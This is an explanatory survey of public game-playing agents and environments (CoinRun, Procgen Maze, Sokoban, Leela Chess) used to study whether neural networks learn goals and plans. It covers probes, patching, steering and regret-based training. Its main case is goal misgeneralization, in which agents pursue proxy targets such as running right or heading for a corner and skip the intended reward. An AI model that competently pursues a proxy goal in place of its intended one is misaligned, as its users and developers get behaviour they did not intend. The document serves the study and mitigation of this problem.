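# Released game-playing agents and environments used to study learned goals and planning

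## What is released, and how researchers use it to test for goals and plans

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and rewarding it for the results, often in games. Researchers who want to know whether a neural network has acquired a goal, or whether it works out future moves before it acts, often study small agents that learned a game this way, mostly for practical reasons. Games have exact rules, researchers can make a level with one wall moved in seconds, and the networks are small enough to examine piece by piece. The network studied in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) has 1.29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The chess network studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) has 109 million.

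Much of this work uses a few public releases. The environments include CoinRun and a maze game, both from the Procgen collection of simple video games; MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds; and Craftax, an open-ended survival game. The trained agents include the chess engine Leela Chess Zero and the Atari model zoo, a collection of agents for old console games. For the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, researchers use the Boxoban levels and agents trained on them.

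### From reward to a trained network

At each time step, the agent receives an observation (often just the picture on the screen), chooses an action, and gets back a new observation and a number called the reward. The simulated game is called the environment, and one layout of it is a level. Many environments generate their levels by algorithm, which is called procedural generation, so that the agent keeps meeting new levels and can't succeed by memorizing them.

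Training produces a policy network, which maps an observation to a probability for each action, and usually also a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from the present state. The estimate discounts distant rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ is the reward for the one after it, and E is the average over random outcomes. With γ = 0.99, a 10-point coin fifty steps away adds about 6 to the value of the current position. The policy and value function often share most of their layers and split into two "heads" only at the end.

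The agent plays many episodes in batches. After each batch, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with what the value function predicted. It makes actions that did better than predicted more probable and those that did worse less probable, and it moves the value estimates towards the observed rewards. This cycle repeats, in some cases for hundreds of millions of steps.

That loop includes no explicit planning. An agent is model-free when nobody gives it, or explicitly teaches it, a model of how its environment changes. If a model-free agent plans, it learned to do so because planning increased its reward.

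### One reward, two possible goals

The loop specifies no goal either, apart from the reward, and the reward can leave the goal open. For example, suppose a robot in a small grid of rooms earns 1 point for reaching a charging pad, and a lamp stands on the pad in every training level. One network might learn to head for the pad and another for the lamp. Both earn the same reward in every training level, so no amount of further training on those levels will favour one over the other. If a researcher then puts the lamp in the left room and the pad in the right, the lamp-seeking network will go to the lamp and earn nothing.

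The lamp is a proxy goal, an unintended target that brought as much reward in training as the intended one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues such a target outside its training conditions. The best-known case comes from CoinRun.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the true one, and non-distinguishing otherwise. A few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy. Suppose 1 training level in 200 separates the lamp from the pad, and the best possible average return is 1. A policy that always goes for the lamp, and does so perfectly, still averages at least 0.995. If training has a tolerance of 0.01, meaning it can stop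 at any policy within 0.01 of the best return, it can stop at this one. Their theorem shows more generally that when returns lie between 0 and 1 and the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance, some nearly optimal policy pursues the proxy.

The theorem establishes what is possible, but not how likely training is to find a particular policy. To learn that, researchers have to train networks, or use ones that others have trained, and examine them.

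### What a release can contain

The simulator matters most for the lamp-and-pad question because outside researchers can use it to build the distinguishing levels that training lacked. Without it, they can only watch the agent in situations its makers thought of.

A fixed level set lets different groups test on the same puzzles, so a difference in their results comes from the agents or the methods rather than from one group having drawn easier levels. Boxoban, for instance, has 900,000 standard training levels and separate medium and hard sets, so researchers can test claims about long plans on puzzles that need them.

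The final weights are the trained network itself, so anyone who has them can repeat an experiment on exactly the same network or ask a question its makers never considered. For example, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reused a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained for a study of behaviour. They chose it because it misgeneralizes, it is large enough to be hard to understand, and mazes are easy to visualize.

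To study how a behaviour arose, researchers need intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, saved one every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training a Sokoban agent. Across these checkpoints, the better the network represented its own future moves, the more additional levels it solved when given time to compute before acting. From the final weights alone, they could have established that both abilities existed, but not whether they had developed together.

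With the training recipe (code, settings, reward and training levels), others can train new networks from new seeds, the random starting points of a run. Without these, researchers can't tell whether a finding is general or an accident of one network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed one Sokoban network in detail, then checked four others from different seeds and found the same kinds of structure. Of everything released, a recipe takes the most computation to use, because each new seed requires a full training run.

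The last category of released material is analysis tools and cached data, meaning stored activations, labels and game records. These save researchers weeks of work and make errors easier to find. But groups that reuse them also inherit the original group's choices, such as which concepts to label, and those that start from the same labels tend to ask the same questions.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists qualities that would make a network a good "model organism", the counterpart of the fruit fly in genetics. These include open code, low cost, a replicable training process with open data, several copies trained from different random seeds, and some resemblance to the systems people care about. The paper adds that commonly used networks have met only some of these conditions.

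### Reading a network with a probe

Researchers can see where the agent goes by watching it in a distinguishing level. To learn what inside the network sends it there, and whether the network already represented the route three steps earlier, they look at the activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way from observation to action.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. The researcher records the activations in thousands of positions, labels each one (for example, "the agent will turn left at the next junction"), fits the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple model can read.

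The information a probe finds in a network's activations may have been just as readable in the network's input. To test this, researchers train a baseline probe of the same kind, with the same labels, on the raw observation. Suppose a probe on a maze agent's activations predicts the next turn correctly in 900 of 1,000 test positions, and the baseline probe does so in 880. In most of these mazes, the walls and the target are evidently enough to predict the turn, and the network's own processing has added a net 20 correct predictions.

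The probe's improvement over the baseline can be expressed as a share of the largest improvement possible. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses such a measure, with the score for always guessing the most common answer as the baseline. If the baseline is instead the baseline probe's score of 88%, the probe's 90% gives (0.90 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about 17% of the possible improvement. With a baseline of 50%, the same score would give 80%. With 1,000 positions, each score has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so the two-point difference could partly be luck. The maze agent may well have a plan that the test positions were too easy to reveal.

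On a Sokoban board, no box will ever cross most squares, so a probe that always answers "never" gets high accuracy without using the network's activations. Bush and colleagues therefore report macro F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and gives each possible answer equal weight. Jenner and colleagues also trained their probe on a copy of the chess network with random weights, where it predicted a future move with 15% accuracy, against 92% on the trained network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a made-up task with random labels, which it can solve only by memorising. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews these controls and reports that linear probes tend to do well on the real task and badly on the made-up one, as intended, while non-linear probes more often do well on both. *Excess Separability*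 (2026), summarising earlier work, explains that a flexible enough probe can recover anything computable from the input. A linear probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the network may hold it in another form or another layer.

Probing for goals has a further difficulty, because the candidate goals are usually visible objects. A probe for the position of a lamp will succeed on almost any network that processes images, whether the agent seeks the lamp, avoids it or ignores it. Probes for future actions are more informative because those actions are not visible in the image. Even then, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, a probe finds a correlation and does not show whether the network uses the information.

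### Changing a network to see what it uses

To answer that question researchers interfere with the network while it runs.

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations on one input with those from another. For example, two levels might differ only in whether the lamp is on the left or the right. Researchers run the network on the lamp-right level and store its activations. They then run it on the lamp-left level, overwrite the activations in one part of the network with the stored values, and let the remaining layers run normally. That part might be a whole layer or a single channel, which is one of the grid-shaped maps of activations in a convolutional layer (a layer that scans an image patch by patch). If the agent now heads right, its choice depended on information about the lamp carried by that part.

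Mini and colleagues studied eleven channels that seemed to mark the position of the cheese, the target in their mazes. They replaced the channels' activations with activations from other mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11% of cases, so the channels carry mostly cheese position, along with some other information.

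Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, describe a limit of patching one part of a model at a time. Suppose part A feeds part B. Patching A makes B recompute from its new input, while patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither experiment shows what B contributes once A has changed, so both can miss an interaction between the two. When they tested for this directly on a known circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, the interaction was tiny. Changing the upstream part shifted the downstream part's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring for that circuit, but interactions could be larger in other circuits or models.

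Ablation removes a part, typically by setting its activations to zero, and measures what stops working. It is crude, because zero may be a value that the network never meets in normal play, and the damage may come from the strangeness of the input to later layers. It also matters how much one removes. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues cleared the memory of 37 channels that they believed to hold the plan, and the share of levels solved fell by 41.3%. Clearing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. (The terms are not stable across papers. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists some that count ablation as a form of activation patching.)

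Steering changes activations during a run to produce a behaviour that the researcher has predicted. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, and added vectors from their probes to the agent's activations to make it take the long one. This worked 98.8% of the time in the network's last layer, compared with an average of 27.8% for random vectors of similar size.

Yet Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues got a very different result from a similar probe on their own Sokoban network. The probe predicted the agent's direction of movement with an F1 score of 72.3%, but when they edited the activations to match a different direction, the agent moved in that direction in only 7.1% of cases. In the later study of that network, representations of the agent's own path affected its actions only while it was not pushing a box. This may explain the difference, because the long route in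 Bush and colleagues' levels involved no pushing. So a steering score applies only to the levels it was measured on, and a low score does not show that the representation never affects the agent's actions.

### Plan, look-ahead and search

Papers use these words loosely, and the evidence that each requires is different.

A plan is a sequence of future actions represented inside the network. Look-ahead means using information about future moves to choose the present one. Search means generating several candidate plans, evaluating them, and choosing one.

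A chess player who sacrifices a knight because they see that it forces a capture and then allows mate has looked ahead. If they also worked through a queen move and rejected it as worse, they searched. To show that a network looks ahead, researchers have to find information about a later move in the network and show that the present move depends on it. To show that it searches, they have to find at least two candidate moves and something that compares them, which is much harder. Jenner and colleagues state that they did not test for search in Leela.

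"Goal" is also ambiguous. In the behavioural sense, an agent has the goal of reaching a lamp if it goes to the lamp wherever researchers put it. In the internal sense, some part of the network represents the target, and changing that part redirects the agent. Researchers can test the behavioural claim with just a simulator, but they need the network's weights to test the internal one.

Four questions therefore apply to each release: what exactly its makers published, what someone not involved in the training can test with it, what people have found with it, and what limits those findings. A finding may be limited by a single seed, a missing baseline, hand-picked levels, or an environment in which pursuing the intended goal always produces the same behavior as pursuing its proxies.

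## CoinRun policies: an agent that runs right instead of seeking the coin

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting a saw or an enemy or falling into a chasm. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns the only reward. CoinRun's designers wanted to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen, and the coin's fixed position hardly mattered for that purpose. But it makes it hard to tell which goal an agent has learned, because running to the right-hand end and seeking the coin earn the same reward in every level.

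### The Procgen release

A revised CoinRun became the first game in OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), a free collection of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. Each level comes from a numbered seed, so researchers can train an agent on one range of seeds and test it on another. In every game, the agent sees a 64×64-pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that they overfitted badly to small sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. An agent that has memorised its levels fails when someone moves the coin, and researchers can't infer from that failure what goal it was pursuing. A standard run of 200 million steps took about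 24 GPU-hours, little enough for a small group to train its own agents.

The package contains games but no trained agents. It has options for the number of levels, the difficulty and the graphics, but not for the coin's position, so moving the coin requires editing the game's C++ source and rebuilding it. The MIT licence allows this, and the code for one game is often fewer than 300 lines.

OpenAI has largely stopped developing the Procgen Benchmark package. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates its last release to January 2022 and lists the accompanying training code as archived. Its package page lists support only for Python 3.7 to 3.10. For newer Python versions, MOSAIC's *Procgen* documentation points to a mirror of the package. The maintainers deliberately leave known bugs in place so that published results stay reproducible. Researchers still train agents on CoinRun,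 as in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compares five agents with different learning and exploration strategies.

### Attribution and editing in a CoinRun network

Trained networks came from a separate project, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), in which Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a network on the original CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only about 1 level in 200. The original game is easier than the Procgen version because it shows the player's velocity in a corner of the image, which Procgen doesn't do by default. They chose a simple network with five convolutional layers and no memory. Since the coin is the only reward, the value function's output is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted for the time it will take.

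To find out what the value function responds to, they used a method called integrated gradients. Let A be the activations of one layer on a given image, and F everything the network computes from that layer onwards. The method scales the activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect of each:

attribution = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

Here ∇F is the sensitivity of the value to each activation, α is the scaling factor, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The attributions add up to V − F(0), which is the value for this image minus the value the network would give if that layer were all zeros. If V is 0.95 and F(0) is 0.80, the attributions total 0.15, perhaps with +0.10 from activations that respond to the coin, −0.04 from those that respond to a saw, and +0.09 from the rest.

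They then reduced the layer's 32 channels to a handful of features and labelled each one by looking at the image patches that activated it most. In the third convolutional layer they found features for saws, for coins, for enemies moving left, and for the agent itself or enemies moving right. Their interface overlays these features in colour on recorded games. They could use it to explain some odd moments, such as when the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin feature.

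To check the labels, they edited the network. To blind it to a feature with direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², which removes the part of the activations that lies along v and keeps the rest. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded which obstacle had caused each failure:

| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
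| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly had the intended effects. The extra failures from right-moving enemies in the third row probably occur because enemies turn round. But the last row shows that the blinding was only partial. Going by these figures, the edit removed about two fifths of the network's ability to avoid saws, so the network must also detect them in some other way.

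Hilton and colleagues do not report blinding the network to the coin, which would help show whether it has learned to seek it. If the network steers by the coin, this edit should leave it lost near the end of the level, but if it just runs right, it should finish about as often as before.

The coin's positive attribution can't settle this because, as Hilton and colleagues point out, a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and get the same total.

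Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only in networks trained on many levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which they call "highly unproven", that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training levels vary enough in the respect that the features describe. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the features they could interpret represented objects. To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated the features without being told the number. With 100 training levels, the networks finished about 63% of new levels, and the raters judged an average of 20% of features interpretable. With 100,000 levels, the figures were about 99% and 84%. The ratings were noisy, though. On one of the 100-level networks, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the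 other 8.75%.

The release includes the weights of the main network, the edited copies, the networks trained on fewer levels, and networks for all 16 Procgen games, along with the interfaces and code. All of the CoinRun networks were trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built CoinRun levels that show whether an agent is seeking the coin or just running right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, and did so consistently across training seeds.

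The same group also tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had released, and it ran past the coin too. The test levels came from the Procgen version of the game, which lacks the velocity display the network had trained with, so the coin's position was not the only change from training.

These failures are hard to count because an agent that runs right will reach many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that ignored the image and chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, chance can't explain the gap of 3.63 points. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent simply avoids more monsters and lava, and so survives to pass more coins. In one of their examples,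 it jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts. So seeing the coin may have affected them somewhat, though clearly not enough to make them go back for it.

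Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made agents pursue it far more reliably, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and then varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in a level. The coin was still always near the end during training, but running to the end no longer guaranteed the reward, so training on many of the levels could correct an agent that did only that.

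Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's behavior without new reward information. Their algorithm compared images from moved-coin levels with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right side of the level and one for getting the coin. After a person chose the coin function, further training raised the share of coins collected to 71.70%. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for outsiders to build on.

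Langosco and colleagues published their modified games and training code. Each network takes about 30 GPU-hours to train. Their paper does not link to trained CoinRun weights, although the maze network that Mini and colleagues later examined came from the same project.

### How rare can the corrective levels be?

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share of moved coins between 0 and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explored that range, but in three small grid worlds of their own instead of CoinRun. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third rewards the mouse for opening chests with keys, and most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key helps. In levels that distinguish the intended goal from the usual pattern, the cheese is away from the corner or the dish,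 or there are 10 keys and only 3 chests. These levels made up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the training levels, with extra runs at 0 and 100%.

When training levels were drawn at random, the mouse in the corner and chest games pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal, while 1% was enough in the dish game. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and a designer who doesn't know the proxy has no obvious way to tell which kind of game they have.

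The remedy from Abdel Sadek and colleagues uses regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the current policy's return. A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. An adversary that picks the training levels with the highest regret will therefore keep picking levels with the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also gets within ε of the best possible return on any mix of levels from the same game.

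In the experiments, the adversary was a store of levels. Prioritized level replay samples new levels, estimates the regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret for training. ACCEL also makes small edits to the levels it has kept. When 1% of the levels in the corner game were distinguishing levels, every version of these methods produced a mouse that went for the cheese, while random sampling did not. ACCEL with exact regret produced agents that pursued the intended goal in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

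That version, however, used an algorithm that solved each level to find the best possible return. Without a solver, the method has to use the best return the agent has achieved on the level. This works badly in the chest game, where an agent seldom gets a high return by luck when chests are scarce, and ACCEL did worse than random sampling there. If training contains no distinguishing levels, the adversary can't find any unless its edits can create them. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

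### Does the agent have the goal of going right?

In an ordinary CoinRun level, the goals "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" produce the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell them apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. Yet the value function peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. In a separate check on 950 images, the value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

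The policy moves right, while the value function rates being at the wall most highly, and neither tracks the coin. The two can differ because the value function doesn't choose actions during play. Inferring the agent's goal from its value function would therefore have given a wrong account of what it does. This limits what the attributions of Hilton and colleagues can establish, since most of them concern the value function.

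Langosco and colleagues offer a formal criterion for whether behaviour such as "moves right" amounts to a goal. It compares two explanations of an observed path: it was produced either by an agent pursuing some reward or by a "device", meaning a fixed rule from what it senses to what it does. Under this criterion, goal misgeneralization requires that the path earn low reward and be more probable under the agent explanation. They calculated this for a grid world. A walker that always headed for the goal's old location was classed as an agent with probability 0.9999, and one that had only memorised a route with probability 0.0674. But they had scripted those paths, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal of moving right rests on watching it play.

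The observed behavior is compatible with something simpler than a goal. A network that outputs "right" by default and "jump" when an obstacle is close would run through the permeable wall, jump forever against the solid one, and ignore the coin. An agent trying to reach the right-hand end should also go left for a while if that were the only route. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Armstrong and colleagues report a test with levels that require this, although anyone could build them from the released source.

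The internal evidence is even weaker. Hilton and colleagues showed through edits that the features for saws and enemies affect what the agent does. They also found a feature for the coin, but did not test its effect on behaviour. None of these studies identifies a part of the network that represents the right-hand end of the level as a target and then changes that part to redirect the agent.

The network may have no part that computes which direction to go. The reward lay to the right in all 100,000 training levels, so a constant preference for "right" in the final layer would have been enough, with no need to compute the direction from the image. A probe can't detect a quantity that never varies, and patching in activations from another level would leave the preference unchanged. An agent whose target moves from level to level is a much better subject for finding where a network represents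 direction.

CoinRun could still provide a useful comparison between two networks trained from the same seed, one with the coin always at the end of the level and the other with 2% of the coins moved. Researchers could then look for what the coin-seeking network has that the other lacks. Training both would take about 60 GPU-hours, based on the training time Langosco and colleagues report.

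## Maze policies: locating and moving a goal inside a network

In Maze, another Procgen game, a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and has to find a piece of cheese. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one route joins any two squares, and that route differs from level to level. An agent can't solve these mazes by always preferring one direction, as it could in CoinRun.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks on this game, placing the cheese at random within the top-right n×n squares of each maze, with a different n from 1 to 15 for each network. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network with n = 5. It has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters and no memory of earlier steps. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes and earned 10 points whenever it reached the cheese. They chose it partly because it misgeneralizes. It was also the first network they opened,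 and when they first published results they wrote that it was the only one they had looked at, so they did not pick it from the 15 for its clear results.

Their code, procgen-tools, is public, along with data from the experiments. It includes an editor for changing a maze by hand. They also built a viewer that shows the network's activations and updates them as the maze changes.

In training, running right earned the full reward in CoinRun, but going to the top-right corner of these mazes earned less than seeking the cheese did, because the cheese could be several squares away. "Go to the corner" is therefore not quite a proxy goal. A policy that headed for the top-right region and then looked for the cheese would have earned the full reward.

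### When the mouse goes for the cheese

When the cheese is outside the training region, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. To find out what determines where it goes, Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept only those where the cheese was outside the training region and the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner at a fork. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

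They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese in a given maze. Using three distances, it was right in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing. Always answering "yes" would have been right in 71.4%, so the regression avoided about 38% of the errors that approach would make.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
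|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Fork to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Fork to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

A negative coefficient means the mouse is less likely to go for the cheese as that distance grows. Mini and colleagues trust the signs of the coefficients more than their sizes. The cheese's distance from the corner matters most, even though the cheese is not on the way to the corner in any of these mazes.

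The third row is the most surprising. If an agent only maximizes discounted reward, the number of steps to the cheese should matter, not the straight-line distance. Cheese on the other side of a wall can be two squares away and still take thirty steps to reach. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, had proposed testing for this effect before the work began, so the group did not find it by chance while searching the data.

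Still, the evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is weaker than for the other two. The two distances from the fork are strongly correlated (0.886), which makes their effects hard to separate. In the group's regressions on 13 of the 15 networks, the coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, while the other two coefficients were negative in all 13. The coefficient listed for straight-line distance is also positive in a regression on six distances for the main network.

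Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. The regression shows that the choice is partly predictable, but it would also be predictable if the network followed a single rule that weighs closeness to the corner against closeness to the cheese. Neither description accounts for the maze in which the mouse came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner, or for the mazes in which it went to neither place.

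Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested simpler explanations on a maze network from the same release. With no cheese in the maze, the network gave more than 80% probability to moving up. To test whether this was a fixed habit, they built a maze in which the mouse could go up or get closer to its target by going left, and the network gave 96% probability to left. They also considered whether the corner might be a first stage on the way to the cheese. But when they put the mouse in the corner and the cheese at the bottom left, the network gave less than 10% probability to moving left, towards the cheese, and about 51% to moving down. Each test used a single hand-picked maze, which is enough to rule out a simple rule but not to establish how the network usually behaves.

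The group had expected a mixture of influences because of shard theory, which models an agent as a collection of influences on its decisions, each active only in some contexts. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* examines whether the cheese affects the mouse only within a certain area around it, and notes that how to define a shard mechanistically is still an open question. Without such a definition, it is hard to say what finding inside a network would count against the theory.

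Before publishing its results, the group used the first post in the series *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023; TurnTrout is Turner's forum pseudonym) to ask the public to predict them. The group asked for probabilities on questions such as how much of the network someone would need to edit to redirect the mouse, and promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive. Three people who answered in detail gave probabilities of 10%, 10% and 0.5% that the network had a single objective that it planned over. All three thought it most likely that the network held something stranger than either one objective or several. One of them, who had already talked to the team a little, expected straight-line distance to matter but not walking distance. Recording such predictions makes it harder for readers to decide afterwards that the results were obvious.

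### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Peli Grietzer, one of the group, looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. The group found eleven channels that behaved this way by eye.

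The main test of these channels was the patching experiment described earlier, run on 200 mazes. Patching changed the move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The 40% may understate the channels' influence, because the same move at a fork often leads toward both cheese positions.

A second measurement gave a weaker result. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the network's action probabilities over every free square:

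| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The top-left figure is higher than either figure for the random channels, but it would be close to zero if the cheese channels carried only the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly influence the policy in general. The average also includes many squares where the mouse has no real choice, so it can hide a large change at a single fork. The random channels are a useful control because moving the cheese made no clear difference to their effect.

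Next they tried to move the target by setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to another part of the maze, and letting the rest of the network run normally. The mouse often went to that part and ignored the real cheese. One grid cell covers about one and a half maze squares in each direction, so the edit sets an approximate target rather than an exact square.

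To measure how well this works, they used the normalized path probability. For a route of t steps, let pᵢ be the probability that the network gives to the correct move at step i. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Suppose a route has three steps, and the network gives the correct moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their product, 0.432, is the chance that the mouse walks the route without a wrong or wasted step. The score is the cube root of this product, about 0.756. Taking the root lets researchers compare short routes with long ones, since otherwise every distant square would score close to zero.

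Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one activation in channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited one in each of the eleven channels. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the group did not find. They had tuned the edit size by hand on one maze, choosing +5.5.

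These scores are easy to misread because a geometric mean can be high even when the mouse is likely to take a wrong turn. Suppose a ten-step route has nine corridor steps at 0.99 and one fork where the correct move gets only 0.05. The mouse would complete the route less than 5% of the time, yet the score would be 0.73, higher than both averages above. The scores are good for comparing edits on the same squares, but they don't measure the share of mazes in which the mouse arrived.

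The edits worked much better near the route from the start to the top-right corner than further away from it. When the group replaced all eleven channels with activations from a maze with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right. So edits that target places away from the usual route often fail to override whatever draws the mouse to the corner.

### The cheese vector

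Before it found these channels, the group had already made the mouse ignore the cheese with a simpler method. They showed the network two pictures of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, with the mouse at its starting square in both. The difference between the two sets of activations in the middle layer is the cheese vector:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

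They then subtracted this vector at every step as the mouse moved. For example, suppose the layer had only two activations, which at the starting square were (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector would be (1, 1), and subtracting it at that square would give exactly the activations without the cheese. After the mouse moved, the activations might be (4, 1). Subtracting the same vector would give (3, 0), which might not match the activations at the new square without the cheese. It was therefore unclear whether the method would work beyond the first step.

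In most of the 100 mazes tested, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork. Adding the vector had almost no effect. Random numbers of similar size made the policy partly incoherent, so the effect of subtracting the vector did not come from disturbance alone. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, and usually failed otherwise.

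Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector removes the network's ability to detect cheese at one location. This would explain why the vector transfers only between mazes with the cheese in nearly the same place, and why adding it has no effect, since the network already detects the cheese well. In two of the mazes the group shows, subtracting the vector produced the same behaviour as deleting the cheese from the image, but in a third the mouse moved differently. The explanation is a good approximation, but it is not known what else the vector changes.

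The group built a second vector, for the top-right corner, using a maze altered so that the mouse could get further into that corner. Adding the vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Mini and colleagues also added the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector, and both effects appeared in the example they show. Turner and others applied the same kind of vector arithmetic to language models later that year.

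### Is it a goal or a percept?

Mini and colleagues describe the cheese channels as a representation of one of the network's goals. When they published, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation, when it might only record where the cheese is. If someone hides your keys and tells you they are in the kitchen, you will go to the kitchen, but your goal will still be to find your keys.

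Most of the evidence fits the reader's description. The channels follow a visible object. Subtracting the cheese vector has an effect similar to hiding the cheese, and adding the vector has no effect. The mouse sometimes ignores an edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so a false cheese signal seems to influence it about as much as a true one. None of the edits gives the mouse a goal other than cheese.

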